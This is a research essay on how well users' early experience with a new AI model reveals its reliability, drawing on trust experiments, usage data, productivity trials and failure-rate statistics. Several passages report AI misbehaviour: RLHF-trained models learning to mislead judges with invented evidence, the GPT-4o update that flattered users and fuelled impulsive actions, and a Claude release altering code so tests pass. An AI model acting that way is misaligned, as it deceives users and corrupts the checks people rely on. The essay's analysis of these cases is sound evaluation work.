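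The experts who never came to trust the system much were also right not to, because it was wrong more than half the time. Their trust was arguably better calibrated than the novices', who overestimated the system's accuracy regardless of the order in which they saw its outputs. Nourani and colleagues conclude that novices over-relied on the system because they couldn't recognise its errors, and suggest that novices who could might react as the experts did. However, participants didn't have to act on the system's labels, so the over-reliance is inferred from their ratings.

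### Does the effect show up in what people do?

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a second experiment, which recorded students' decisions. The students used a working system that searched 30 cooking videos for particular actions and objects to check whether a kitchen was following its rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. Four rules involved things the system recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Each of the 110 students included in the analysis started with one of these two sets, and about half also saw explanations of the system's answers.

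Students who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules and relied more on their own viewing, but they underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at. Those who saw its strengths first judged those strengths more accurately but trusted wrong answers more often. Both effects were modest, each accounting for about 6% of the relevant variation. Explanations didn't remove either effect. They made students more confident in predicting what the system would do, but no more accurate. With or without explanations, students' predictions were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

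Tolmeijer and colleagues ran a longer experiment, in which 201 people completed three sessions over about a week. In each session, participants searched for housing that met a list of requirements. Only one of 12 houses fitted each list, and finding it earned a bonus of 25 pence. Participants could search by hand or ask a recommendation system, whose advice was either always right or always wrong within a session. There were eight groups, one for each possible sequence of sessions with right or wrong advice.

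Among people who had one good session, those who had it first reported higher average trust than those who had it last (p = 0.013). Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter, but here too, average trust can differ even if the first session has no lasting effect. Someone whose trust matched the share of sessions so far that were good would report 100%, 50% and 33% if the good session came first, and 0%, 0% and 33% if it came last.

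Their other results suggest that trust can recover. Among groups with two good sessions, the order made no significant difference to average trust. People whose first session was bad and whose next two were good raised their trust after the second session and again after the third. Their behaviour recovered too. These are the four groups that received good advice in the last session, with figures for its two tasks:

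| Sessions with good advice | Asked for the suggestion | Submitted it, of those who asked |
|---|---|---|
| Third only | 63%, 63% | 67%, 73% |
| Second and third | 65%, 69% | 53%, 72% |
| First and third | 58%, 58% | 71%, 93% |
| All three | 73%, 69% | 84%, 89% |

After two bad sessions, people asked for help about as often as those who had just had a good one, and most of them submitted the house the system suggested. People still relied on the system most when every session had been good. With about 25 people per group, the smaller differences are weak evidence.

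Participants could also open the suggested house and check it against the list, so submitting it didn't require much trust. When the suggestion was bad, only about 15% of those who looked at it submitted it. They were more like a programmer who runs the tests before accepting a model's code than someone who accepts a medical answer without checking it.

### Where the results conflict

The newest and largest of these experiments, reported in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, AAAI 2026), found much weaker effects. Across two studies, 713 people saw blurred photographs, each with a box that a fictitious classifier had supposedly drawn around a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it.

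In the first study, the classifier was right 60% of the time overall. Depending on the group, its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, stayed constant, or fell from 80% to 40%. The order of the errors mattered only for difficult images with a misplaced box. On those images, people who had seen most of the errors early agreed with the classifier 19% of the time, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness were nearly identical, between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7.

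The second study is closer to a model launch. In the first session, the classifier was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while it was supposedly updated. In the second session, everyone saw the same images and the classifier was right 60% of the time. Participants' earlier experience had no significant effect on trust or on agreement, which was between 61% and 63% in all three groups. The researchers suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. But no group went through the same change without the announcement, so the study can't rule out that the earlier impressions simply faded.

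Some of the conflict with the insect experiment comes from the designs. Nourani and colleagues put every error at one end of the sequence, so some participants saw 21 failures in a row, whereas Pesenti and colleagues only changed how often errors occurred. The task also differed. Anyone can see when a box has missed a face in a fairly clear picture, so people don't need a general opinion of the system to judge its output. This would explain why the order mattered only on the hard images. Sample size may also have contributed, since the groups in the insect experiment had about 28 people each and those in the newer studies about 120.

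Earlier findings also conflict. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan that found no order effect on trust across several sessions, although letting people correct the model lowered their trust overall. By contrast, Tolmeijer and colleagues cite work on robots in which early unreliability damaged trust more than later unreliability.

None of these experiments used a language model, and there still seem to be no direct replications with frontier models. The results could differ in either direction. A wrong paragraph is often harder to spot than a misplaced box, which would put more users in the novices' position. But users can also question a language model and ask it to try again.

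### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm even when it would do better than a person, compares errors by machines with errors by people, whereas order experiments compare early errors with late ones. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lost confidence in an algorithmic forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants who had watched the algorithm perform were especially likely to avoid it, even when they had seen it beat the human.

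Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. They also acknowledge evidence that people turn to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. Both findings can hold if people start with a favourable view of algorithms but judge their mistakes harshly. A new model with a good reputation would then start with high trust, which its first visible failure could badly damage.

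Algorithm aversion may apply less to the choice between two AI models. Dietvorst and colleagues compared an algorithm with a human, but a programmer disappointed by a new model will probably go back to an older one, which also makes mistakes. Professionals can also usually edit a model's output, and *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst's follow-up, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts.

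### What users do over hundreds of sessions

Usage records cover much longer periods than experiments do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, users did so in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent, from start to stop) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision, from new users inspecting each step before it happens, and so rarely needing to interrupt, to experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.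 The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

If first impressions fixed people's trust, these rates should have stayed roughly flat. Their gradual rise fits trust that builds with experience, but part of it may come from more cautious users leaving. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, and 20 approve everything automatically from the first day. If all 20 stay and 50 of the other 80 leave, the share of automatic approvers rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. People whose first experience was bad would be among those who left, so the data can't show whether their distrust would have lasted.

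The most experienced users are also unusual. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions averaged about five or more a day.

Automatic approval is also an imperfect sign of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts before the company made automated checks the default for many customers in August. The company attributes that rate partly to habit.

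Anthropic also tracked the longest turns, the top one in a thousand. These grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without clear jumps when new models came out. If each launch had suddenly raised users' trust, we might expect such jumps. The smooth growth suggests that users' trust was partly in Claude Code as a product and carried over from one model to the next. This is weak evidence, since turn length also depends on the model's speed and the difficulty of the work, and the typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout. It still counts somewhat against the idea that people reset their expectations after an update, although people in a five-minute image task have much less invested in the old version.

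### Do a model's first users stay?

*State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the OpenRouter gateway published in January, found that some models' early users were more likely to keep using them than people who came later, as might be expected if good first impressions lasted. The study grouped users by the month they started using a model and counted how many were active in later months. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. The gap was even wider for GPT-4o Mini, between users who started in July 2024, when OpenAI launched it, and everyone who started later.

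The study attributes this to what it calls the "Cinderella glass slipper" effect. Some customers have a valuable task that no existing model can do, so they try each new model on it. When one succeeds, they build their software around it, and replacing it becomes expensive. The venture capital firm a16z adds in *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* that later users are often experimenting more casually or already have what they need elsewhere.

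On this account, early users stay because the model does what they need, and they would have stayed even if their first day had been frustrating. Several details support this explanation over one based on first impressions. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no loyal group, so novelty alone did not keep people. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back months later. The study suggests that they had tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better for their work, although it did not survey them. Even in the two 40% groups, most early users had left by the fifth month.

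Later groups also had different alternatives. Someone who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May reached their fifth month in October, while someone who started in September reached it the following February, when newer models were available. This difference in timing may explain part of the early users' apparent loyalty.

Early impressions could still contribute to retention. A customer who is impressed in the first week may be more willing to build software around the model, and may then stay after the enthusiasm fades because replacing the model would be difficult. Retention figures can't separate this effect from fit, because they don't record whether a customer's first requests went well. The figures also have the usual gaps of gateway data, but they give little support to the idea that a strong launch impression keeps users by itself.

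### From a short task to a working week

The insect and kitchen tasks each took about 20 minutes. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, which is 60 times as long. With that much use, an early run of luck should soon become a small part of a person's experience. Professionals have also usually used earlier models before they try a new one. Someone who has used four earlier versions starts with an opinion of the whole family, which experiments with an unfamiliar classifier can't reproduce.

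The difference between experts and novices is more likely to carry over, because it depends on whether people can see errors, not on how long they work. A lawyer testing a model on contracts is like the entomologists, but she is closer to a novice when the model builds a financial spreadsheet. Long use corrects misplaced trust only if people find out about the mistakes, so she could keep trusting the spreadsheets too much for months.

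Bad first impressions probably last longer than good ones when people are free to switch systems. Tolmeijer and colleagues paid participants an extra pound for each return session, so people who had received bad advice mostly came back and saw the system improve. A professional with a bad first impression can stop using the model, and then gets no evidence that would change their mind.

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of succeeding at each task, independent of the others, and people try three tasks and give up if two or more fail. About 10% of people will abandon the model after an unlucky start, so they won't see later results that could change their minds. Another 51% will see three successes and may think the model is better than it is. But they will keep using it and see an average of two failures in their next ten tasks, which can correct their opinion if they notice them.

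Going back to a model is also easy, at least for customers of a gateway, as the returning DeepSeek users show. Frequent releases give people more reasons to try again. If Pesenti and colleagues are right that an announced update resets expectations, and this also holds for language models, a programmer who gave up on a model in June could judge its October successor without much prejudice.

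## Why can a new model seem better in use than it is?

Experience corrects a mistaken impression of a model only if people can tell good output from bad, which is difficult. They tend to assume that a model that does one task well will also do the next one well. Its mistakes may be fluent and well argued, and users often have only a few minutes to check its output. Work can also feel faster with a model when it isn't, and a model that agrees with its users is pleasant to work with even when they are wrong.

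### Guessing from a few answers

Nobody can try a model on everything, so people guess how it will do on new tasks from the few they have seen it do. They judge one another the same way. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar: you might expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too. Such guesses work fairly well for people because human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. A model, however, can fail at something that seems easier than what it has just done.

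Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show that these guesses can make a more capable model do worse in practice. In their example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its user, knowing this, gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its user decides that it is good at mathematics in general and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three kinds are equally common, the first model answers all its questions correctly and the second only two thirds.

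To measure how people make these guesses, the researchers asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants the model's answer to a different question and let them revise their estimate. The 18,972 responses cover 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to arithmetic. Most random pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change them. On random pairs, the average chance of a revision predicted with BERT was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. The higher chance after a wrong answer fits the research on algorithm aversion.

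The researchers then tested eight models, using BERT's predictions to estimate what people would believe about each one. They scored each belief with the formula *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*). Here *b* is the believed probability that the model will answer correctly, *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and *α* is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. Someone with these priorities should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). That gives a threshold of 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. These are the scores of four of the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

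| Threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. This is probably because people who see a stronger model give more right answers expect more of it everywhere, including on questions it will get wrong.

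The reversal is small, though. At the 99% threshold, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a sample of 500 question pairs, so the order could be partly chance. The result suggests that GPT-4's failures were about as hard to predict as those of much weaker models such as Alpaca. It doesn't mean that a cautious person would be safer with Alpaca, because the scale removes the advantage of making fewer mistakes.

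Participants saw only one answer before revising their estimate, and nobody told them which model had written it. No one seems to have repeated the study with models from 2025 or 2026. Today's frontier models would not make Llama-2's mistake of getting a basic arithmetic question wrong after correctly working out an economic quantity. But their abilities are still uneven. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 impressed Every's testers with its coding but got quotations wrong.

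### Training on human approval

People may also misjudge the answers they see, because developers may unintentionally train models to make wrong answers more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The developer then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If a wrong answer looks right to the raters, the training rewards it, along with whatever made the error hard to spot.

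In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes people worse at judging a model's output. One small model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. 35 people, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another small model wrote Python programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

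The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one built from votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This was a reasonable substitute because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

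| Task | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised judges' approval rate for the models' outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved the models' accuracy. The question-answering model became better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass every test a judge thought of but fail the full set of tests.

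In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results. During training, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. A model trained this way can learn only to sound right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

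Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. In the original set-up, accuracy stayed near 50%. The table above therefore probably overstates what ordinary training does. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human judges, so they have not shown that the effect disappears. Neither group trained a frontier model, so the size of any such effect in current products is unknown.

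The judges also did poorly before the training, and those results don't depend on the disputed step. The judges of the question-answering model were wrong over 40% of the time, when guessing between the two possible answers would give an error rate of 50%. They had three minutes, but a passage of 5,000 tokens takes around a quarter of an hour to read. Someone who tries a new model on a long report between meetings is similarly short of time to check its answers.

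### Fluent and detailed explanations

An explanation can make people too confident in a model's answer even if no one has trained the model to persuade them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so researchers can calculate how strongly it favours one answer over the others. This confidence is a reasonable guide to accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but users normally see only the text. In the paper's made-up example, the model gives its answer a probability of 46%, but a person who reads the explanation thinks the answer is 95% likely to be right.

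The 301 participants judged answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. When they saw the models' normal explanations, they tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. Steyvers calls this the "calibration gap" in an announcement by his university, UC Irvine (2025). The models' internal confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the participants did.

A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. When the explanation opened with wording that matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements improved on both measures.

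The study's design partly explains the overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A participant who expected the models to perform as well as usual would have seemed overconfident. The effect of length is harder to attribute to the design, and it matters for new models because a longer, more polished answer is one of the first differences that a user notices.

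Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a similar test with DeepSeek R1, a model from 2025 that writes out its reasoning before answering. High-school graduates judged its answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which were too hard for most of them to check. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people, and the study's figures imply these acceptance rates:

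| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". But their figures support a more favorable view of full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by only two. With around 100 wrong answers in each condition, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. More worryingly, people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown. Asking a model to argue against its own answer looks promising, but there is little evidence for it.

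Asking a model whether it is sure is also a weak check on its answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's, by up to 19.5% on mathematics problems. Their confidence was better calibrated when the answer seemed to come from the user. A user could therefore paste the model's answer into a new conversation and present it as their own, though this only reduces the bias. Models also misjudge which tasks they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model stayed overconfident after repeated failures, though some Claude models became much less so. Newer models did not consistently do better.

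### Feeling faster

A trial by METR showed that skilled people could badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When they could use AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

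The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI typically took 119, and the developer believed it had taken 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the lower end contradicts what the developers believed. Experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a 39% saving and machine learning experts 38%.

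Screen recordings may help explain the mismatch. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said the work took less effort, which they may have mistaken for taking less time, but Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation unclear.

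The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, whether or not they used AI. But a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never sees how long the other way would have taken. More experience with a model doesn't provide this comparison, so the mistake could last beyond the first week.

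People can also underestimate the time they save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a well-defined coding task, in which participants estimated their gain at about 35% but actually gained more. People's sense of how much time they saved seems to be unreliable in both directions.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. It applied to early-2025 tools and to experts working on large projects they knew very well. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found it much harder to believe that newer mid-2025 models were slowing him down, and warned against citing the result even three months later. He also kept some tasks out of the study because they felt too important or daunting to risk having to do them without AI.

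That problem was much worse in the follow-up. METR (2026) began it in August 2025 and reported it in February 2026, covering more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

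METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI saved 10% of the time on two-thirds of tasks and 60% on the rest, and developers submitted only the first kind, the study would find a saving of 10%, although the average across all tasks would be about 27% if they were equally long. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

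METR thinks AI probably sped these developers up by early 2026, but it can't say by how much. People report much larger gains. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Part of this gap between speed and value may be real, because AI makes it easy to do extra tasks of little value, such as building a dashboard nobody needs.

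METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have been more careful because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have given it too much weight. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. These findings don't measure the gap between felt and real speed with a current model, and people's reluctance to work without AI is making that gap harder to measure.

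### An update that users liked

The clearest case of a model that seemed better than it was is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

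The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably favoured such answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

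OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks. Its automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the users seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. But nobody was specifically checking for sycophancy, and the launch process had no test for it.

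OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the unease of a few testers. The A/B test was poor protection in this case because it relied partly on thumbs-ups, the same kind of evidence as the new reward. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will probably do well in such a test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

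In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Its second account said that problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, could now block a release even when the A/B results looked good. OpenAI was adding tests for sycophancy, planned to give testers' judgements more weight, and might let volunteers try some models before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not done so this time because it expected users to notice little difference.

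These accounts come from the company that made the mistake, but they are unusually detailed and don't flatter it. They describe one update to one model, so they can't show how common the problem is now. Other companies have the same incentive, however. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argues in Interconnects' *Crafting a good (reasoning) model* that flattery can decide which of two otherwise similar answers people prefer. A special version of Meta's Llama 4, which the company never released, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. Lambert found that version very odd to talk to, and when he asked its name, it began by praising the question.

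A professional may mistake a model's agreement for competence. A consultant who asks a model to review her plan may think better of both the plan and the model if it praises the parts she was already proud of. She would have learned more about the model by giving it a plan with a flaw she already knew about.

### What first use can detect

The GPT-4o episode is also good evidence that informal testing is useful. At OpenAI, only testers who had talked to the model noticed anything wrong before the launch, and Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over their judgment.

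In his talk, Lambert asks why some models that do brilliantly on benchmarks are "a total flop in normal use". He answers that developers work hard to improve what they can measure, and other qualities suffer. For example, developers often reward a coding model when its code passes automated tests. Users of one Claude release complained that it would alter code just to make the tests pass. A benchmark that only counts passed tests would record this as a success, but a programmer who read the code might notice the problem in an afternoon. One open-weight reasoning model would think for minutes when someone said "hi", which a user could discover with a single message.

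Benchmarks can also miss a model's good qualities. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, did only slightly better than its predecessors on standard evaluations, and Lambert considers it an odd release. But people liked its humour, and he was still using it regularly months later.

A pleasant personality can also mislead users. Willison quotes Thane Ruthenis, who suspects that much of the affection for an earlier Claude model came from its personality rather than its intelligence. Ruthenis at first found the summaries from OpenAI's Deep Research tool dense and intelligent, but after more use he decided that most of them were ordinary AI "slop" underneath. This is one person's experience, but it fits the finding that people respond to how an explanation is written.

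In their first few days with a new model, users probably learn most about what they can observe directly, such as its tone, speed, needless formatting or habit of ignoring instructions. They learn much less about whether its unfamiliar claims are true or how often it fails, because a few days provide only a small sample. Some models have also seemed worse at launch than they turned out to be, so bad first impressions call for caution too.

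A tester's experience also affects what they notice. OpenAI's testers knew how the company wanted its models to behave, and they had spent a lot of time with earlier versions. Most users in the A/B test had no reason to look for sycophancy and may simply have enjoyed the conversation. Even the testers couldn't say exactly what was wrong, which made their warning easy to dismiss. A vague worry like theirs is more useful if someone turns it into a specific test, such as asking the old and new versions to assess the same bad idea.

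## How much can a week of heavy use show about reliability?

Suppose a professional uses a new model heavily for a week, giving it 60 tasks and checking every result. That sample is large enough to reveal a bad model but far too small to distinguish a good one from a very good one. Even this much holds only if the week's tasks resemble the work the model will do later.

### No failures in sixty tasks

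Suppose the model fails each task with probability *p*, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that *n* tasks in a row all succeed is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Sixty clean tasks therefore leave a failure rate of up to about 5% possible. These are the chances of a clean week at several true failure rates:

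| True failure rate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failure in 60 tasks | 55% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial had it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that seeing no cases doesn't mean the drug is harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also works for subgroups. If only 12 of the 60 tasks were spreadsheets, the exact formula allows a failure rate of up to 22% on spreadsheets, regardless of the results on the other 48 tasks.

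A clean week is still useful evidence. Suppose the user initially thinks the model is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% failure rate. After 60 tasks without a failure, the chance that the rate is 10% falls to about 0.3%. If the two possibilities were 1% and 2%, the same 60 tasks would raise her confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 65%.

A single failure is also hard to interpret. One failure in 60 is a rate of 1.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to nearly 8%. Someone who drops a model after its first mistake may be reacting to chance.

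### Comparing two models

Most adopters want to know whether the new model is better than the one they already have. For two failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of tasks each model needs is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, detecting a small one requires a very large sample.

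| Failure rates compared | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 30% and 60% | about 40 |

A week is enough to tell apart the models in the bottom row, which succeed 70% and 40% of the time. At 60 tasks a week, telling apart the models in the top row would take about nine months of use for each, and by then both would probably have successors. The difference between them still matters in practice, because the worse model makes twice as many errors for someone to find and fix.

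Giving both models the same tasks helps, because hard tasks then affect both equally. But even in the best case, where the better model never fails a task that the worse one completes, detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2% would take around 800 tasks.

Software can run far more tests than a person can, but someone has to write a reliable check for each task. These checks are easier to write for code than for legal advice.

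### Sixty tasks from six projects

The calculations so far treat tasks as independent, but the tasks in a week's work rarely are. A programmer may take ten tasks from each of six projects, and a model that handles a project's structure once will probably handle it again. If each project supplies *m* tasks and the correlation between results within a project is *ρ*, then *n* tasks are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones.

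With *ρ* = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 60 tasks carry about as much information as 16 independent ones.

| Correlation within a project | Effective number of tasks | Upper bound on failure rate after a clean week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 32 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 16 | 17% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

These bounds are rough because they treat the effective number as a real count. If each project instead has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1), a correlation of 0.3 gives a bound of about 11%. Both methods give a bound at least twice the 5% from the simple rule. Nobody knows the right correlation for a particular person's work, so 0.3 is only an illustration. When outcomes within a project are correlated, a task from a seventh project gives more evidence about reliability than an eleventh task from the first.

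### What more hours don't supply

A failure can be too rare for most users to see in a week but common across an organisation. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful, such as deleting files it should have kept, in one task out of 1,000. About 94% of people who give it 60 tasks in a week won't see it happen. But if 500 employees each use it that much, the organisation will have about 30 such incidents a week. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take around 3,000 tasks without a failure, or 50 weeks of one person's heavy use.

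Those employees will also bring different files and habits, and the rule of three applies only to tasks like those in the sample. An accountant who tests a model in November doesn't see how it handles year-end accounts. If that work makes up a tenth of her tasks for the year and the model fails half of it, the model will fail at least 5% of her tasks that year, even if it makes no mistakes in November.

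Someone who gives the model only day-long jobs, one at a time, can test it on just five in a working week. Even if all five succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Sixty successes on half-hour tasks don't rule out that rate for day-long jobs if longer tasks are harder.

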